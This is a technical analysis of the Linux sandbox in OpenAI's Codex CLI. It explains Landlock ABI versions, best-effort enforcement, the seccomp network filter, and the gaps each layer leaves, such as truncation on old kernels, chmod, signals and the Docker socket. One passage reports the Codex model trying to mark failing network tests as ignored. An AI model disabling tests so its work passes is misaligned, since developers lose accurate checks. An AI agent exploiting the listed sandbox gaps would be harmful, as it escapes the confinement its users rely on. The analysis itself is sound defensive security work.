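| 12 | Limits on capabilities (the separate powers that make up administrator rights) and on namespaces | Expected in 7.4 |

The first eight releases come from *landlock(7)*. The next two come from the Linux kernel documentation for 7.1, which stops at version 9, and Salaün's guide for 7.2, which stops at version 10. Landlock's maintainer submitted the no_new_privs option with other changes for 7.3 on 20 August 2026, in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (Salaün, 2026). A day later, pr-tracker-bot (2026), an automated account on the kernel's mailing lists, reported the merge in the same thread.

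Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026, according to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026), so Landlock versions 1 to 11 are all in released kernels. Salaün's guide of October 2026 also describes version 12, but in July that version was still a set of proposed patches, *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, and the changes submitted for 7.3 do not include it. The earliest release that can include it is therefore 7.4, which was still in testing in November and was expected in final form around 20 December.

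Long-lived machines may not get version 12 soon after that. Distributions often build on the kernel that receives long-term support, and this year's may be 7.3, which has version 11. Larabel (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements, AMD Ryzen Zen 6 Preparations*, expected it to be 7.4, but a day later Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, said he was planning on 7.3, as TecAdmin reports.

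A higher number does not always mean a tighter sandbox. Versions 7, 8 and 11 add no new restriction on what a command may do:

- Version 7 concerns the system log. By default, the kernel logs a refusal if a program runs into limits that it set for itself, but not if the limits came from the program that ran before it. Codex's commands belong to the second group, because the helper sets their limits.
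- Version 8 helps programs that already have several threads when they restrict themselves. The helper has only one.
- Version 11 sets no_new_privs only if the kernel has accepted the ruleset. The helper needs the flag for its seccomp filter anyway, so it would gain little.

The network versions work with port numbers rather than addresses. Even a DNS lookup, which turns a host name into an address, takes three rules in Salaün's example: one for TCP connections to port 53, one for sending UDP packets to port 53, and one that lets the kernel choose a local port for those packets. Version 9 restricts connections to a socket server only if the server started outside the sandbox, so a test could still connect to a server it had started itself.

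Version 12 lets a process give up particular namespaces and capabilities for itself and its children. User namespaces are a risk because an ordinary process gains capabilities inside one that let it reach kernel code it normally couldn't. According to the patch series, advisories for several 2026 vulnerabilities recommended turning off user namespaces for ordinary users as a temporary measure. Version 12 offers an alternative, since turning them off also takes them away from programs that use them for isolation.

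Codex requests the rights of version 5 and none of the later additions.

### Why the release number can mislead

The table lists releases of the *mainline* kernel, which Linus Torvalds publishes. Distributions modify this kernel, and many *backport* features or fixes, meaning they copy them from newer releases into an older kernel. The manual page therefore gives the release numbers only as a rough guide and advises programs to query the ABI version instead.

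Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, for example, has kept kernel version number 5.14 since 2022, while Red Hat has added code from much later releases. The table lists ABI version 1 for 5.14, but a particular Red Hat kernel may report a higher version. It is unlikely to report a lower one, since a vendor can add Landlock features but has little reason to remove them. However, a vendor can build its kernel without Landlock or leave it switched off.

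For the same reason, knowing the distribution is not enough to tell which Landlock version a machine has. Ubuntu 22.04 first came with Linux 5.15, but Canonical also offers newer kernels for it, so two machines running it can have different Landlock versions.

### How best-effort mode works

A program cannot request all 16 file rights on every kernel, because `landlock_create_ruleset` fails with `EINVAL` if the list of handled accesses contains a right that the kernel does not support.

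Best-effort mode avoids this by cutting the request down to what the kernel supports. Salaün's guide shows the procedure in C, and the Landlock library that Codex uses does the equivalent:

1. The program asks the kernel for its ABI version.
2. It removes every right newer than that version from the list of handled accesses.
3. It removes the same rights from each rule, because a rule can allow only handled accesses. If a rule has no rights left, the program skips it.
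4. It enforces what remains.

Codex can restrict 13 of the 16 access rights under Landlock ABI version 1, 14 under version 2, 15 under versions 3 and 4, and all 16 from version 5 on.

When the program enforces the ruleset, the library reports one of three outcomes. *Fully enforced* means the kernel applied everything the program requested, *partially enforced* means it applied some of it, and *not enforced* means it applied nothing.

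"Fully enforced" means that the kernel enforces every right the program requested. A program that requests only the 13 rights of version 1 gets full enforcement on any kernel with Landlock, even one that can't stop it from emptying every file the user owns. Codex requests more rights, so it gets only partial enforcement on such a kernel, although its ruleset is at least as strict there. On Linux 7.3, Codex gets full enforcement of the 16 file rights it requests, although the kernel supports 17.

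### What this means on three distributions

The table below uses the kernels that three widely used distributions first shipped with, and the Landlock ABI version of the matching mainline release. A backport or a newer optional kernel would provide more Landlock protection.

| Distribution | Kernel | ABI | Rights that Codex's ruleset loses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04 | 5.15 | 1 | `REFER`, `TRUNCATE`, `IOCTL_DEV` | Partially enforced |
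| Debian 12 | 6.1 | 2 | `TRUNCATE`, `IOCTL_DEV` | Partially enforced |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | 6.8 | 4 | `IOCTL_DEV` | Partially enforced |

Debian 13, with Linux 6.12 and ABI version 6, is new enough for full enforcement.

All three kernels in the table enforce Codex's main rule that a command cannot open a file for writing, create one or delete one outside the writable roots. Most accidents that a sandbox should prevent, such as a script deleting the wrong directory, involve one of these actions.

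The smallest gap is on Ubuntu 24.04, where commands can send control commands to devices, such as those that set a terminal's mode or operate a graphics card. Codex's write rules limit the risk. Outside the writable roots, a command can open devices other than `/dev/null` only for reading, so it can send them only the control commands they accept through a read-only descriptor. Salaün mentions two old terminal commands that let one program control others on the same terminal, but both now normally require administrator rights.

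Even with version 5, the limit applies only to devices that a command opens after the ruleset takes effect, so it does not affect terminals that the command inherits as its input or output.

### Emptying files below ABI version 3

Landlock ABI versions 1 and 2 cannot stop a command from truncating a file. A command in Codex's sandbox on Ubuntu 22.04 or Debian 12 can therefore empty a file outside the writable roots if the user's ordinary permissions allow it.

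The rule against writing does not close this gap, because Linux treats changing a file's length as separate from opening the file for writing. For example, the `truncate` system call works on a path and never opens the file. In the formula from the previous section, truncation needs the set *A* = {`TRUNCATE`}. If the kernel does not support this right, the handled accesses *H* cannot include it. *A* ∩ *H* is then empty, so Landlock permits truncation everywhere without any rule allowing it.

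Most accidental truncation still fails. If a shell script redirects its output into `/home/ana/.bashrc`, the shell opens the file for writing and truncates it in a single step. The open needs `WRITE_FILE`, so the kernel refuses it and the file keeps its content. The gap matters mainly for programs that change a file's length without opening it for writing, which few everyday tools do.

A malicious test script could empty files on purpose, destroying Ana's notes or the source code in her other projects. This can be a serious loss if she has no backup. The script could not write its own text into the files, so it could not plant a command in `.bashrc`. An emptied settings file can still weaken security if a program treats an empty file as "no restrictions".

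The gap also exists in `read-only` mode, where a user would expect an approved command to leave every file alone.

On ABI version 3 and above, Codex's ruleset closes this gap. Salaün strongly recommends granting the rights to write and truncate together or not at all, because they overlap in confusing ways. For example, some file systems let a program shorten a file it has open for writing by calling `fallocate`, which does not need the `TRUNCATE` right. Codex follows the recommendation, so a command can use `fallocate` this way only on files it may also truncate.

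### Moving files on ABI version 1

An older kernel makes Codex's sandbox looser for most rights but stricter for `REFER`, because every ruleset denies `REFER` and a program on ABI version 1 cannot allow it. In the formula, `REFER` is in *H* but never in any *R(d)*.

On Ubuntu 22.04 with its original kernel, a command therefore cannot move `/home/ana/project/src/util.py` to `/home/ana/project/lib/util.py`, even though it is allowed to write to both folders. It also cannot hard-link a file from one folder into the other. It can still rename `util.py` within `src`, so editors that save by writing a temporary copy beside the file and renaming the copy keep working.

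`mv` can handle the resulting `EXDEV` error by copying instead, but `git mv` has no such fallback and fails. A build tool that assembles its output in one folder and then moves it into place may also fail. If it falls back to copying, another program may read the output before the copy is complete, whereas a rename would have put it in place in a single step.

The error message, "invalid cross-device link", is confusing because both folders are on the same disk. Codex treats it as an ordinary failure, as it does the refused hard link in the previous section.

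If a program needs to move files between directories and the kernel offers only ABI version 1, the manual page advises against restricting the program with Landlock at all. Codex cannot follow this advice selectively, because it does not know in advance whether `npm test` or a build script will move files. It enforces the ruleset anyway. This protects more commands, but it gives users on old kernels a reason to run failing tools outside the sandbox, where none of the rules apply.

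### The argument over best-effort mode

Salaün argues for best-effort mode because a developer cannot know which kernel an application will run on, and should protect users as far as each kernel allows. The alternatives for Codex look worse. If Codex had required version 5, it would have refused to run sandboxed commands on all three kernels in the table. Many users would probably have switched to `danger-full-access`, which removes the rule against writing to avoid a gap in the rule against truncation. If Codex had requested only the 13 oldest rights everywhere, the sandbox would have behaved more consistently, but it would have allowed truncation even on kernels that can block it.

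The drawback of the mode is that the same setting gives different protection on different machines. Suppose a security team tests `workspace-write` on Debian 13 laptops and finds that a command cannot empty a file outside the project. The team then allows Codex on Debian 12 build servers, where the same Codex version and settings let a command empty such a file. The `config.toml` file does not show this difference.

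Best-effort mode also partly defeats the purpose of handled accesses, which is to keep kernel updates from making a sandbox stricter. Codex already requests 16 rights, so when Ana upgrades from Ubuntu 24.04's kernel to a newer one, her unchanged copy of Codex begins to restrict device commands too. A program that opens a terminal device itself to get the window's width might work before the upgrade and fail afterwards.

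Developers usually guard against differences between kernel versions by testing. According to Salaün, programs should handle the rights that their developers have tested on a kernel supporting all of them. Testing then covers the strictest behaviour, since older kernels only allow more. This works for truncation and device commands but not for `REFER`, because version 1 refuses moves that newer kernels can allow. OpenAI would also have to test on a version 1 kernel to find the tools that break there.

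On balance, best-effort mode is a reasonable choice for a tool that has to run on whatever machine a developer owns. The remaining objection is that it reduces protection without telling the user, which Codex could fix while keeping the mode.

### Does Codex tell the user?

In the January 2026 code, when Landlock was still the default, Codex's function returns an error only if the library reports "not enforced". Full and partial enforcement both count as success, and the command starts. A user on Ubuntu 22.04 therefore gets no message that the kernel does not enforce three of the 16 rights.

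Printing the library's answer would not help much, because "partially enforced" covers both Ubuntu 24.04, where only device commands are unrestricted, and Ubuntu 22.04, where a command can empty the user's files and cannot move its own files. A useful message would have to give the ABI version or name the missing rights. The helper is also a poor place to print it, because it starts afresh for every command and shares its output with the command, so the warning would appear repeatedly in the text that the model reads. The main Codex process could query the version once at the start of a session, since the query restricts nothing and needs no special privileges.

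Until a tool reports the Landlock version, users have to find it themselves. The line "landlock: Up and running" in the kernel log confirms that Landlock is on but does not give the version. On a mainline kernel, users can look up the release number from `uname -r` in the table above. On a vendor's kernel, only the query is reliable.

### Errata: fixes that the version number does not show

An ABI version describes which features a kernel has, but two kernels with the same version can still behave differently if only one has a bug fix. Landlock therefore has a second number for *errata*, which are fixed bugs that programs may need to know about. A program reads this number by passing a different flag to `landlock_create_ruleset`. Each bit stands for one erratum and is 1 if the running kernel has the fix. For example, 5 (101 in binary) means that the kernel has the fixes for errata 1 and 3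 but not for erratum 2.

Salaün's current guide lists four errata. Errata 1 and 2 concern rules that blocked too much: limits on TCP ports also affected other protocols, such as SCTP, and limits on signals could stop threads of the same process from signalling each other. Codex's ruleset uses neither kind of limit. Erratum 4 changes which right a program needs to create a *whiteout*, a marker that a layered file system uses to record that a file has been deleted. Codex allows both the old and the new right in its writable roots, so the change makes no difference there.

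Erratum 3 is the bind mount bug from the previous section, and it affects the core of Landlock's file rules. Suppose an administrator has bind-mounted `/srv/data/current` at `/home/ana/project/data`, and a test in the sandbox is working in the folder `data/batch7`. A clean-up job outside the sandbox then moves `/srv/data/current/batch7` to `/srv/data/old`. The test is still in the folder, but the folder is now outside the directory tree that the mount exposes. The kernel calls such a directory *disconnected*.

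A disconnected directory has two paths up the tree, one from the folder's new location to the root of its own file system and the other from the mount point, `/home/ana/project/data`, to `/`. A kernel with the fix collects the rights on both paths. A kernel without it could miss some of them, and its check that a moved or linked file doesn't gain rights could then give the wrong result. A process could use this to widen its own access.

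Kernel developers file each erratum under the lowest ABI version it affects, and this one is filed under version 1. The bug can therefore exist on any kernel in the table that lacks the fix, including those where Codex gets full enforcement. It occurs only when the command can reach a bind mount and a directory moves out of that mount while in use. This is unlikely on an ordinary laptop but more plausible in a development container that mounts the project from the host, because programs outside the container can move the same files.

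Salaün nevertheless advises almost all programs to ignore errata, because a check can reduce protection. Codex's function does not check them. If it refused to use Landlock on a kernel without the third fix, it would lose every file rule to avoid a rare flaw in one of them. Even a kernel that reports every listed fix may still have known bugs, since developers need not list a security fix that legitimate programs would never notice. Users receive the third fix through kernel updates, and a distribution can backport it to an old kernel without changing the ABI version.

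## What do Codex's Landlock rules leave unrestricted?

Even on a kernel that enforces all 16 file rights, a command in legacy Landlock mode can do things a user might expect the sandbox to stop. It can change a file's permissions, which no Landlock version can prevent. It can also send signals to the user's other programs. Later Landlock versions can block this, but Codex requests only the file rights of version 5. Codex deliberately allows some other actions, above all reading the whole disk. The seccomp filter closes some of these gaps, but in this mode the helper installs it only if the policy restricts the network.

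### What "read-only" protects

Salaün lists nine families of system calls whose effects on files Landlock cannot yet restrict. Ordinary Linux permissions still apply to all of them:

| Calls | Effect | What ordinary permissions require |
|---|---|---|
| `stat`, `access` | Look up a file's size, owner, permissions and times, or test whether the process may open it | Permission to pass through the folders above it |
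| `chdir` | Change the working directory | Permission to enter the directory |
| `chmod` | Change a file's permissions | Ownership of the file |
| `chown` | Change a file's owner or group | Ownership for a switch to another of the user's own groups, administrator rights for a new owner |
| `setxattr` | Attach extra labels to a file | Usually permission to write to the file |
| `utime` | Set a file's timestamps | Ownership, or write permission to set the current time |
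| `flock`, `fcntl` | Lock a file, or adjust a descriptor | An open descriptor |

According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Permissions*, commands with `read` access to a path cannot create, modify, rename or delete files there. Legacy Landlock mode enforces this for a file's contents and name, but does not protect its permissions, labels or timestamps. A command can list the names in a folder outside the writable roots but cannot change them, because renaming and deleting need rights that Codex grants only inside those roots.

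The most likely harm is accidental. If a build script runs `chmod -R` on the wrong path, it can remove Ana's permission to open her own documents, even in `read-only` mode. The contents survive, and she can restore the permissions if she knows what they were. On a shared server, loosening permissions by mistake is worse, since a command could make a private key readable to every account. Changed timestamps can cause errors in programs that rely on them. For example, `make` compares modification times to decide which files to rebuild, so it may skip one that needs rebuilding.

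Codex's seccomp filter does not block the calls that change a file's permissions, owner or timestamps. It could not block `chmod` only outside the project, and blocking it everywhere would break build tools that need it to mark programs as executable. With Bubblewrap, the default since March 2026, the kernel refuses all of these changes on read-only mounts.

Salaün writes that future versions of Landlock will be able to restrict these calls. Until then, "read-only" in legacy mode means that a command cannot change a file's contents or location.

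### Files that are already open

Landlock does not restrict files and directories that a process opened before it enforced the ruleset. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026), the design document for kernel developers, explains that the kernel checks access rights when a process opens a file and ties the result to the file descriptor.

This matters for Codex because the helper starts with whatever descriptors the main Codex process passes on, and the command inherits them. Codex connects standard input to an empty source and collects the output, so these give the command little. An inherited log file or network connection would be more serious. Rust's standard library reduces the risk by marking the files and sockets it opens so that the kernel closes them when the process starts another program. However, this protection depends on every part of Codex following the same convention, and Landlock would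 not catch a mistake. OpenAI's developers also worried about inherited sockets in August 2025.

A process can still list the contents of a directory through a descriptor opened before the ruleset took effect, but if it uses that descriptor to open a file inside, the kernel checks this as a new request against the ruleset.

If a sandboxed command opens a file and sends the descriptor to an unrestricted program, the descriptor also keeps the limits it had when the command opened the file. Otherwise, the command could get around its own ruleset by asking a less restricted program to act on the file, which is called a *confused deputy* attack.

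The right to send control commands to devices, `IOCTL_DEV`, works in the same way. When a process opens a device, the kernel records whether the ruleset allows control commands on it, and checks that record for each later command. No refusal is recorded for a terminal that the process inherited, so all control commands on it still work. Salaün explains that rights are tied to descriptors because equivalent sequences of operations should have the same result under the same restrictions. For example, truncating a file by its path should succeed or fail just as opening the file and truncating it through the descriptor would.

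On older systems, where one program could insert input into another's terminal, Salaün advises developers to close inherited terminal descriptors or reopen them without the `IOCTL_DEV` right. A few control commands work even without that right, including those that only change how a descriptor behaves.

### Pipes, namespaces and the `/proc` directory

Landlock's file rules depend on a file's place in the directory tree. Pipes, which carry one program's output to another's input, have no place in that tree, and neither do sockets without a path. Both still appear under `/proc`, where the kernel presents information about running processes as files. Each process has a folder there named after its ID. Its `fd` subfolder lists everything the process has open, and its `ns` subfolder contains entries for the process's namespaces, which another process may be able to use to join them.

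No Landlock rule can explicitly restrict these pipes, sockets and namespace entries. Salaün notes that Landlock protects them indirectly, because the kernel lets a process access them only if it could also trace the process that owns them.

Debuggers use the `ptrace` system call to trace other programs, which lets them read a program's memory and change what it does. If Landlock didn't limit tracing, a sandboxed command could take over Ana's editor, which runs without restrictions, and make it write to `.bashrc`. Every Landlock ruleset therefore restricts tracing automatically, whichever rights it handles.

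The rule depends on the layers of rulesets that each process has accumulated, which Salaün calls its *domain*. If *D(p)* is the sequence of layers on process *p*, then

*p* may trace *q* only if *D(p)* is an initial part of *D(q)*.

Suppose Codex's helper applies layer *L₁* to a test runner, and the runner applies another layer *L₂* to one of its tests. The runner has the sequence (*L₁*) and the test has (*L₁*, *L₂*), so the runner may trace the test but not vice versa. Neither may trace Ana's editor, whose sequence is empty. Two commands that Codex starts separately cannot trace each other either, even if their rules are identical, because the helper creates a new layer for each command.

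This limit also prevents a command in legacy mode from reading secrets, such as an API key, from the environment of the main Codex process, even though Codex's ruleset allows reading everywhere. A process's environment variables appear under `/proc`, but the kernel shows them only to processes that pass the same check. The command can still see which other programs are running and, on most systems, the command lines that started them.

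The seccomp filter is stricter and blocks `ptrace` altogether, so a debugger that uses it fails in the sandbox while the network is off, even on a program that the command itself started. In pull request 20001, of 28 April 2026, OpenAI also blocked two calls that read and write another process's memory directly, to protect the programs that connect sandboxed commands to the network proxy. This change matters most in the default set-up, where Codex enforces no Landlock ruleset and the automatic limit is absent. Bubblewrap provides a separate barrier there by giving the command its own process list and a fresh `/proc`.

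### Restrictions that Codex does not request

Codex uses only the file rights from Landlock ABI version 5, so its Landlock rules don't include the TCP limits introduced in version 4 or anything added after version 5.

**Signals.** Codex's Landlock rules don't restrict signals, although Landlock version 6 can confine them to the sandbox. A *signal* is a short message from one process to another, often a request to stop. Linux lets a process send signals to any other process of the same user, so a test script that cleans up with `pkill node` can stop Ana's development server and parts of her editor as well as its own processes. The seccomp filter, as preserved in *zerobox-linux-sandbox*, doesn't block signals either, so they remain unrestricted in legacy mode. Under bubblewrap, the sandbox has a separate process list, which prevents commands from signalling processes outside it.

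Requesting Landlock's version 6 limit on signals would cause little disruption, since a test runner could still stop its own tests. But Landlock allows no exceptions to the limit, so a command could no longer restart a server that Ana had started in another terminal.

Codex's file rules do not prevent a command from connecting to a Unix socket, even if the socket's path is outside the writable roots. For example, the service behind Docker, a tool for running containers, normally has administrator rights and accepts requests through `/var/run/docker.sock`. A command that can connect to that socket can have Docker change files that the command could not change itself. Landlock does not restrict Docker because the helper did not start it.

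While the network is off, the seccomp filter mostly closes this gap by refusing `connect` for every type of socket. It still allows `sendmsg`, which can send a single message without connecting first to some named sockets, such as those that collect system logs, but not to Docker's, which requires a connection. Landlock version 9 can restrict both calls for sockets with a path.

In legacy mode, the helper installs no seccomp filter if a user sets `network_access = true`, for example so that tests can download packages. Commands can then also connect to any Unix socket that ordinary permissions allow, including Docker's if the user's account has access to it. OpenAI describes Unix socket access as an escape hatch to use sparingly. Users can list individual sockets to allow, but that list is part of the network proxy's configuration.

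Landlock would also be more precise than the filter. A ruleset could allow connections to one database socket and to any server the test had started, while refusing all others.

**TCP and UDP ports.** Landlock versions 4 and 10 can limit the ports that a command uses. Codex does not need these limits with the network off, because the seccomp filter blocks the creation of internet sockets. In legacy mode with the network fully on, neither Landlock nor seccomp limits where a command connects. A port rule would help only a little, because even if it limited commands to port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses, an attacker's server could listen on that port too. The proxy's list of allowed domains suits this problem better.

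**Capabilities and namespaces.** Salaün notes that no_new_privs does not stop a process from gaining capabilities by creating a user namespace. Version 12 can prevent this. Salaün recommends restricting capabilities and namespaces together, because restricting only one still lets a process reach more of the kernel's code. Codex's seccomp filter does not block the calls that create namespaces.

A command cannot escape its restrictions by creating a new namespace, because the ruleset and the filter also apply inside it. The kernel still refuses to let the command mount file systems, so a tool that itself uses bubblewrap would fail in legacy mode. The kernel does allow `chroot`, which changes the directory that a process sees as `/`, but the rules still apply afterward because the kernel attaches them to the directories themselves. The remaining danger is a bug in the kernel code that the extra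 capabilities expose, and neither layer protects against that.

### What Codex allows on purpose

Codex's rule on `/` lets a command read any file Ana's account can read, including her private SSH keys, her browser's files and the source code of her other projects. Landlock can restrict reading, and Salaün's own example allows a program to read only beneath `/usr`.

Even with the network off, the contents of these files can leave the machine. Codex sends whatever a command prints to the model in the cloud, so a test that prints its whole configuration when it fails could send a password to OpenAI without any attack. A command could also copy a secret into the project, where Ana might later commit and publish it.

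No setting makes the old ruleset restrict reading. In the May 2026 code, the legacy function returns an error if the policy restricts reading, and the command does not start. This is safer than ignoring the restriction. Users would rarely see the error because the helper uses bubblewrap for such policies. With bubblewrap, a user can deny reading on `:root` and reopen only the folders that common tools need.

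Codex also grants every right inside the writable roots, including `/tmp`, which other programs share. The ruleset therefore does not protect folders such as `.git` inside those roots, although the April 2026 README mentions mount protections alongside legacy Landlock.

Finally, the rules cover only the commands that Codex starts through the helper. According to OpenAI's July documentation, app connectors and MCP servers, which are programs that give the model additional tools, have their own controls. If Ana installs an MCP server that can edit files, neither Codex's Landlock ruleset nor its bubblewrap set-up limits what the server edits.

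### Which layer covers what

The table describes legacy Landlock mode with the network off, on a kernel with Landlock ABI version 5 or later. It uses the seccomp filter as of May 2026. If the user turns the network fully on, nothing in the seccomp column applies.

| Resource | Landlock | Seccomp | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents outside the writable roots | Blocks changes | – | Reading |
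| File names outside the writable roots | Blocks creating, renaming and deleting | – | Listing |
| Permissions, owners, labels and timestamps | – | – | Changes that ordinary permissions allow |
| Files already open when the rules take effect | – | – | Reading and writing, as far as the descriptor allows |
| Control commands to devices | Blocks them on newly opened devices outside the writable roots, apart from `/dev/null` | – | Devices that the command inherits |
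| Memory of processes outside the sandbox | Blocks tracing | Blocks `ptrace` and direct memory access | – |
| Pipes and namespace entries of outside processes in `/proc` | Blocks access through the tracing limit | – | – |
| Signals to the user's other programs | – | – | All signals that ordinary permissions allow |
| Unix sockets | – | Blocks connections | Single messages to some named sockets |
| TCP and UDP | – | Blocks new internet sockets | – |
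| Namespaces and capabilities | Blocks mounting file systems | – | Creating namespaces and using capabilities inside them |

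## How does the seccomp filter cut off the network?

When the network is off, as it is by default, the sandbox helper installs a seccomp filter before it starts the command, both with bubblewrap and in legacy Landlock mode. The filter makes the kernel refuse the system calls a program needs to open a connection, and does not inspect network traffic. The description below follows the copy of Codex's source in *zerobox-linux-sandbox* from May 2026, except where it gives another date.

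### What the filter receives and returns

At each system call, the kernel runs the filter on a small record with four parts:

- the number of the call, such as 42 for `connect` on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors
- the architecture, a code for the processor family whose call numbers the program is using
- the instruction pointer, the memory address from which the program made the call
- the six argument values, each 64 bits wide, of which many calls use only two or three

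The filter receives only the details of the current system call and keeps no record of earlier ones. If a program writes to file descriptor 5, the filter receives the number 5, which doesn't show whether the descriptor refers to a text file or an open connection. Blocking `write` would also stop programs from saving files, so Codex's filter concentrates on the calls that create and connect sockets.

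The filter returns a 32-bit value. One half specifies an action, and the other can carry a number, such as an error code. Depending on the action, the kernel can allow the call, allow and log it, make it fail with an error, send the process a signal, refer the decision to another process, or kill the thread or the whole process.

Codex's filter allows any system call that matches none of its rules. If a call matches, the kernel skips it and returns the error `EPERM` ("operation not permitted"). The program keeps running and can handle the failure. For example, a package manager that checks for updates at startup can continue without them, whereas a filter that killed the process would end the build.

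### Which calls Codex refuses

Codex has two versions of the filter. The usual one, *restricted mode*, refuses 19 calls outright and two more depending on an argument:

| Purpose | Calls |
|---|---|
| Connecting to a server or another program | `connect` |
| Acting as a server | `bind`, `listen`, `accept`, `accept4` |
| Sending | `sendto`, `sendmmsg` |
| Receiving several messages at once | `recvmmsg` |
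| Inspecting, adjusting or closing down a socket | `getsockname`, `getpeername`, `getsockopt`, `setsockopt`, `shutdown` |
| Tracing other processes or accessing their memory | `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev` |
| Queueing operations for the kernel, including network ones | `io_uring_setup`, `io_uring_enter`, `io_uring_register` |
| Creating sockets, refused unless they are Unix sockets | `socket`, `socketpair` |

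The rule for the last row checks the first argument, the *address family*, which is `AF_INET` for IPv4, `AF_INET6` for IPv6 and `AF_UNIX` for Unix sockets. Linux has dozens of other families, including one for Bluetooth and one for reaching a virtual machine's host. Codex refuses every family except `AF_UNIX` with a single comparison. The family is a 32-bit number in a 64-bit slot, so Codex compares only the lower half, which is the half the kernel uses.

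In pseudocode, the restricted filter does this at every call:

```
if architecture is not the one Codex was built for:
    kill the process
if call is one of the 19 refused calls:
    fail with EPERM
if call is socket or socketpair, and first argument is not AF_UNIX:
    fail with EPERM
otherwise:
    allow
```

The filter checks the architecture first because a call number means different things on different architectures. Number 42 is `connect` on 64-bit Intel processors, but on 32-bit ones it is `pipe`, which creates a channel between two programs. Many 64-bit machines can also run 32-bit programs, and applying the same list to those programs would block the wrong calls and let network calls through. The `seccompiler` library, which turns Codex's rules into a filter, therefore adds the check itself. If a 32-bit program runs in the sandbox, the kernel kills it with the signal SIGSYS, which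 Codex recognises as a sandbox refusal.

Codex can build the filter on two architectures, 64-bit Intel/AMD and 64-bit ARM. On any other, building it fails with an error, so the command does not run.

The helper installs a filter if the policy restricts the network or if Codex manages the session's network through a proxy. Until March 2026, Codex made most sandbox decisions from a single policy covering both files and network. OpenAI (2026) split it into separate file and network policies, explaining that the single policy could not represent some combinations, such as full file access with no network.

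### Three programs under the restricted filter

**`curl`.** Suppose a command runs `curl -I http://openai.com`. `curl` first needs the server's IP address:

1. The lookup code reads `/etc/hosts`, which the sandbox allows, and does not find the name there.
2. To ask a DNS server, it calls `socket` with the family `AF_INET`. The filter returns `EPERM`. On systems that look up names through a local service, the program may create a Unix socket successfully and then fail at `connect`.
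3. Without an address, `curl` typically prints "Could not resolve host" and exits.

No packet leaves the machine. If the command gives a numeric address instead of a hostname, `curl` skips the DNS lookup and fails when it tries to create the socket for the connection.

Many web projects start a server on the developer's own machine and run tests against it. The filter blocks these tests even though their traffic never reaches the network. A server on `127.0.0.1`, the machine's own address, uses the same `AF_INET` family as a connection to the internet, so `socket` fails before the program has given any address.

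In a Codex GitHub issue from June 2025 or earlier, a user's Next.js development server could not listen on port 3000 of `127.0.0.1`, and the tests aborted. The visible part of the issue does not name the operating system. The model suggested replacing the server with a stand-in, pointing the tests at a server that was already running, or having the user share the test output. On Linux, the second option would also fail inside the sandbox, because the filter blocks `connect`. Switching the server to a Unix socket would not help either, because it would still need `bind`, which the filter also blocks.

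The model may also try to disable the failing test. When OpenAI used Codex to work on Codex, the model sometimes tried to mark two tests as ignored because they started a local web server. OpenAI noted that a developer who missed such a change could have disabled the tests for everyone. This happened on macOS, where a different sandbox blocks the network, but the Linux filter causes the same kind of failure. These attempts were one reason for the variable `CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED`, which lets a test check whether the network is off and skip itself if so.

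**A build tool that talks to its child processes.** `cargo clippy`, which checks Rust code for common mistakes, starts other programs and exchanges small messages with them:

1. It calls `socketpair` with the family `AF_UNIX`, which creates two sockets already connected to each other. The filter allows this.
2. It starts a child process, which inherits one of the two ends.
3. One process writes to its end with `write`, and the other reads with `recvfrom`. Neither call is on the list.

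A tool that uses a socket pair slightly differently could still fail. The C function `send` uses the `sendto` system call on both architectures Codex supports, so a program that sends to its child process with `send` gets `EPERM`. A program also gets `EPERM` if it calls `shutdown` on its end of the pair to signal that it has finished.

### The rule that was backwards

In May 2025, the filter blocked 18 calls outright. A comment in OpenAI's pull request 1086 says to allow `AF_UNIX` and deny everything else, but the code blocked Unix sockets and let programs create internet sockets. This happened because the code tested whether the socket family was equal to `AF_UNIX`, and the filter refuses calls that match.

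Ordinary programs still could not reach the network, because the filter refused `connect` and every call that sends to an address. But the filter relied entirely on refusing those calls, because the socket rule, which should have been a second barrier, did not block network access.

The same pull request contains seven network tests, and all of them missed the mistake. They run these commands in the sandbox with a two-second limit:

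- `curl` and `wget` on `openai.com`
- `ping` on `8.8.8.8`
- `nc` on port 80 of the local machine
- `ssh` to `github.com`
- a name lookup with `getent`
- a Bash redirection that opens a connection to port 80 of the local machine

A test passes if its command exits with a nonzero code. OpenAI also counts a missing program as blocked so that the tests pass on minimal machines. The `nc` and Bash commands fail on any machine that has no server on port 80, with or without a sandbox. No test checks that its command succeeds outside the sandbox.

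The tests can catch a complete failure of the filter if the machine is online and has `curl`, but they cannot show which rule stopped a command. A better test would call `socket` directly for each family and check for `EPERM`. The newer code has six tests that check which filter Codex selects for a given policy, but not how the kernel responds to that filter.

### How the list changed

The backwards rule was discovered because it broke a legitimate program. *Fix AF_UNIX, sockpair, recvfrom in linux sandbox* (Thompson, 2025) traced the system calls of `cargo clippy`, which would not run in Codex. `socketpair` failed with `EPERM`, and so did a `recvfrom` that tried to read 8 bytes.

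Pull request 2309, merged on 14 August 2025, corrected the socket rule, applied it to `socketpair` as well, and removed `recvfrom` from the list. The old code had blocked `socketpair` entirely, though its author wondered in a comment whether to allow it.

This change added a test that creates a pair of Unix sockets inside a `read-only` sandbox, writes "hello_unix" at one end and checks that the same text arrives at the other. Unlike the other network tests, it checks that the sandbox doesn't block too much. It sends the text with `write`, so it doesn't cover the `send` problem.

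On 9 December 2025, pull request 7779 removed `sendmsg` and `recvmsg` from the list. The immediate reason was that `shell-tool-mcp`, a Codex component that runs shell commands, could not work with a Bash process in a read-only sandbox. OpenAI also gave a general argument, discussed below.

On 28 April 2026, pull request 20001 added two calls for direct memory access, `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev`, to those the filter blocks. According to *fix(network-proxy): harden linux proxy bridge helpers* (viyatb-oai, 2026), the programs that connect commands to the proxy run under the same user as the command, so the command could have read or changed their memory.

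The same pull request marks these programs as *non-dumpable*, so the kernel blocks other processes of the same user from accessing their memory. The filter alone could not block this access, because Linux also exposes a process's memory as a file under `/proc`, and the filter cannot check which file a program is opening.

### Is the file descriptor the right boundary?

OpenAI argued in pull request 7779 that a sandbox should prevent a command from getting a dangerous file descriptor rather than rely on blocking the calls that use one. It also said that `send` and `recv` were already allowed and could do much the same as `sendmsg` and `recvmsg`.

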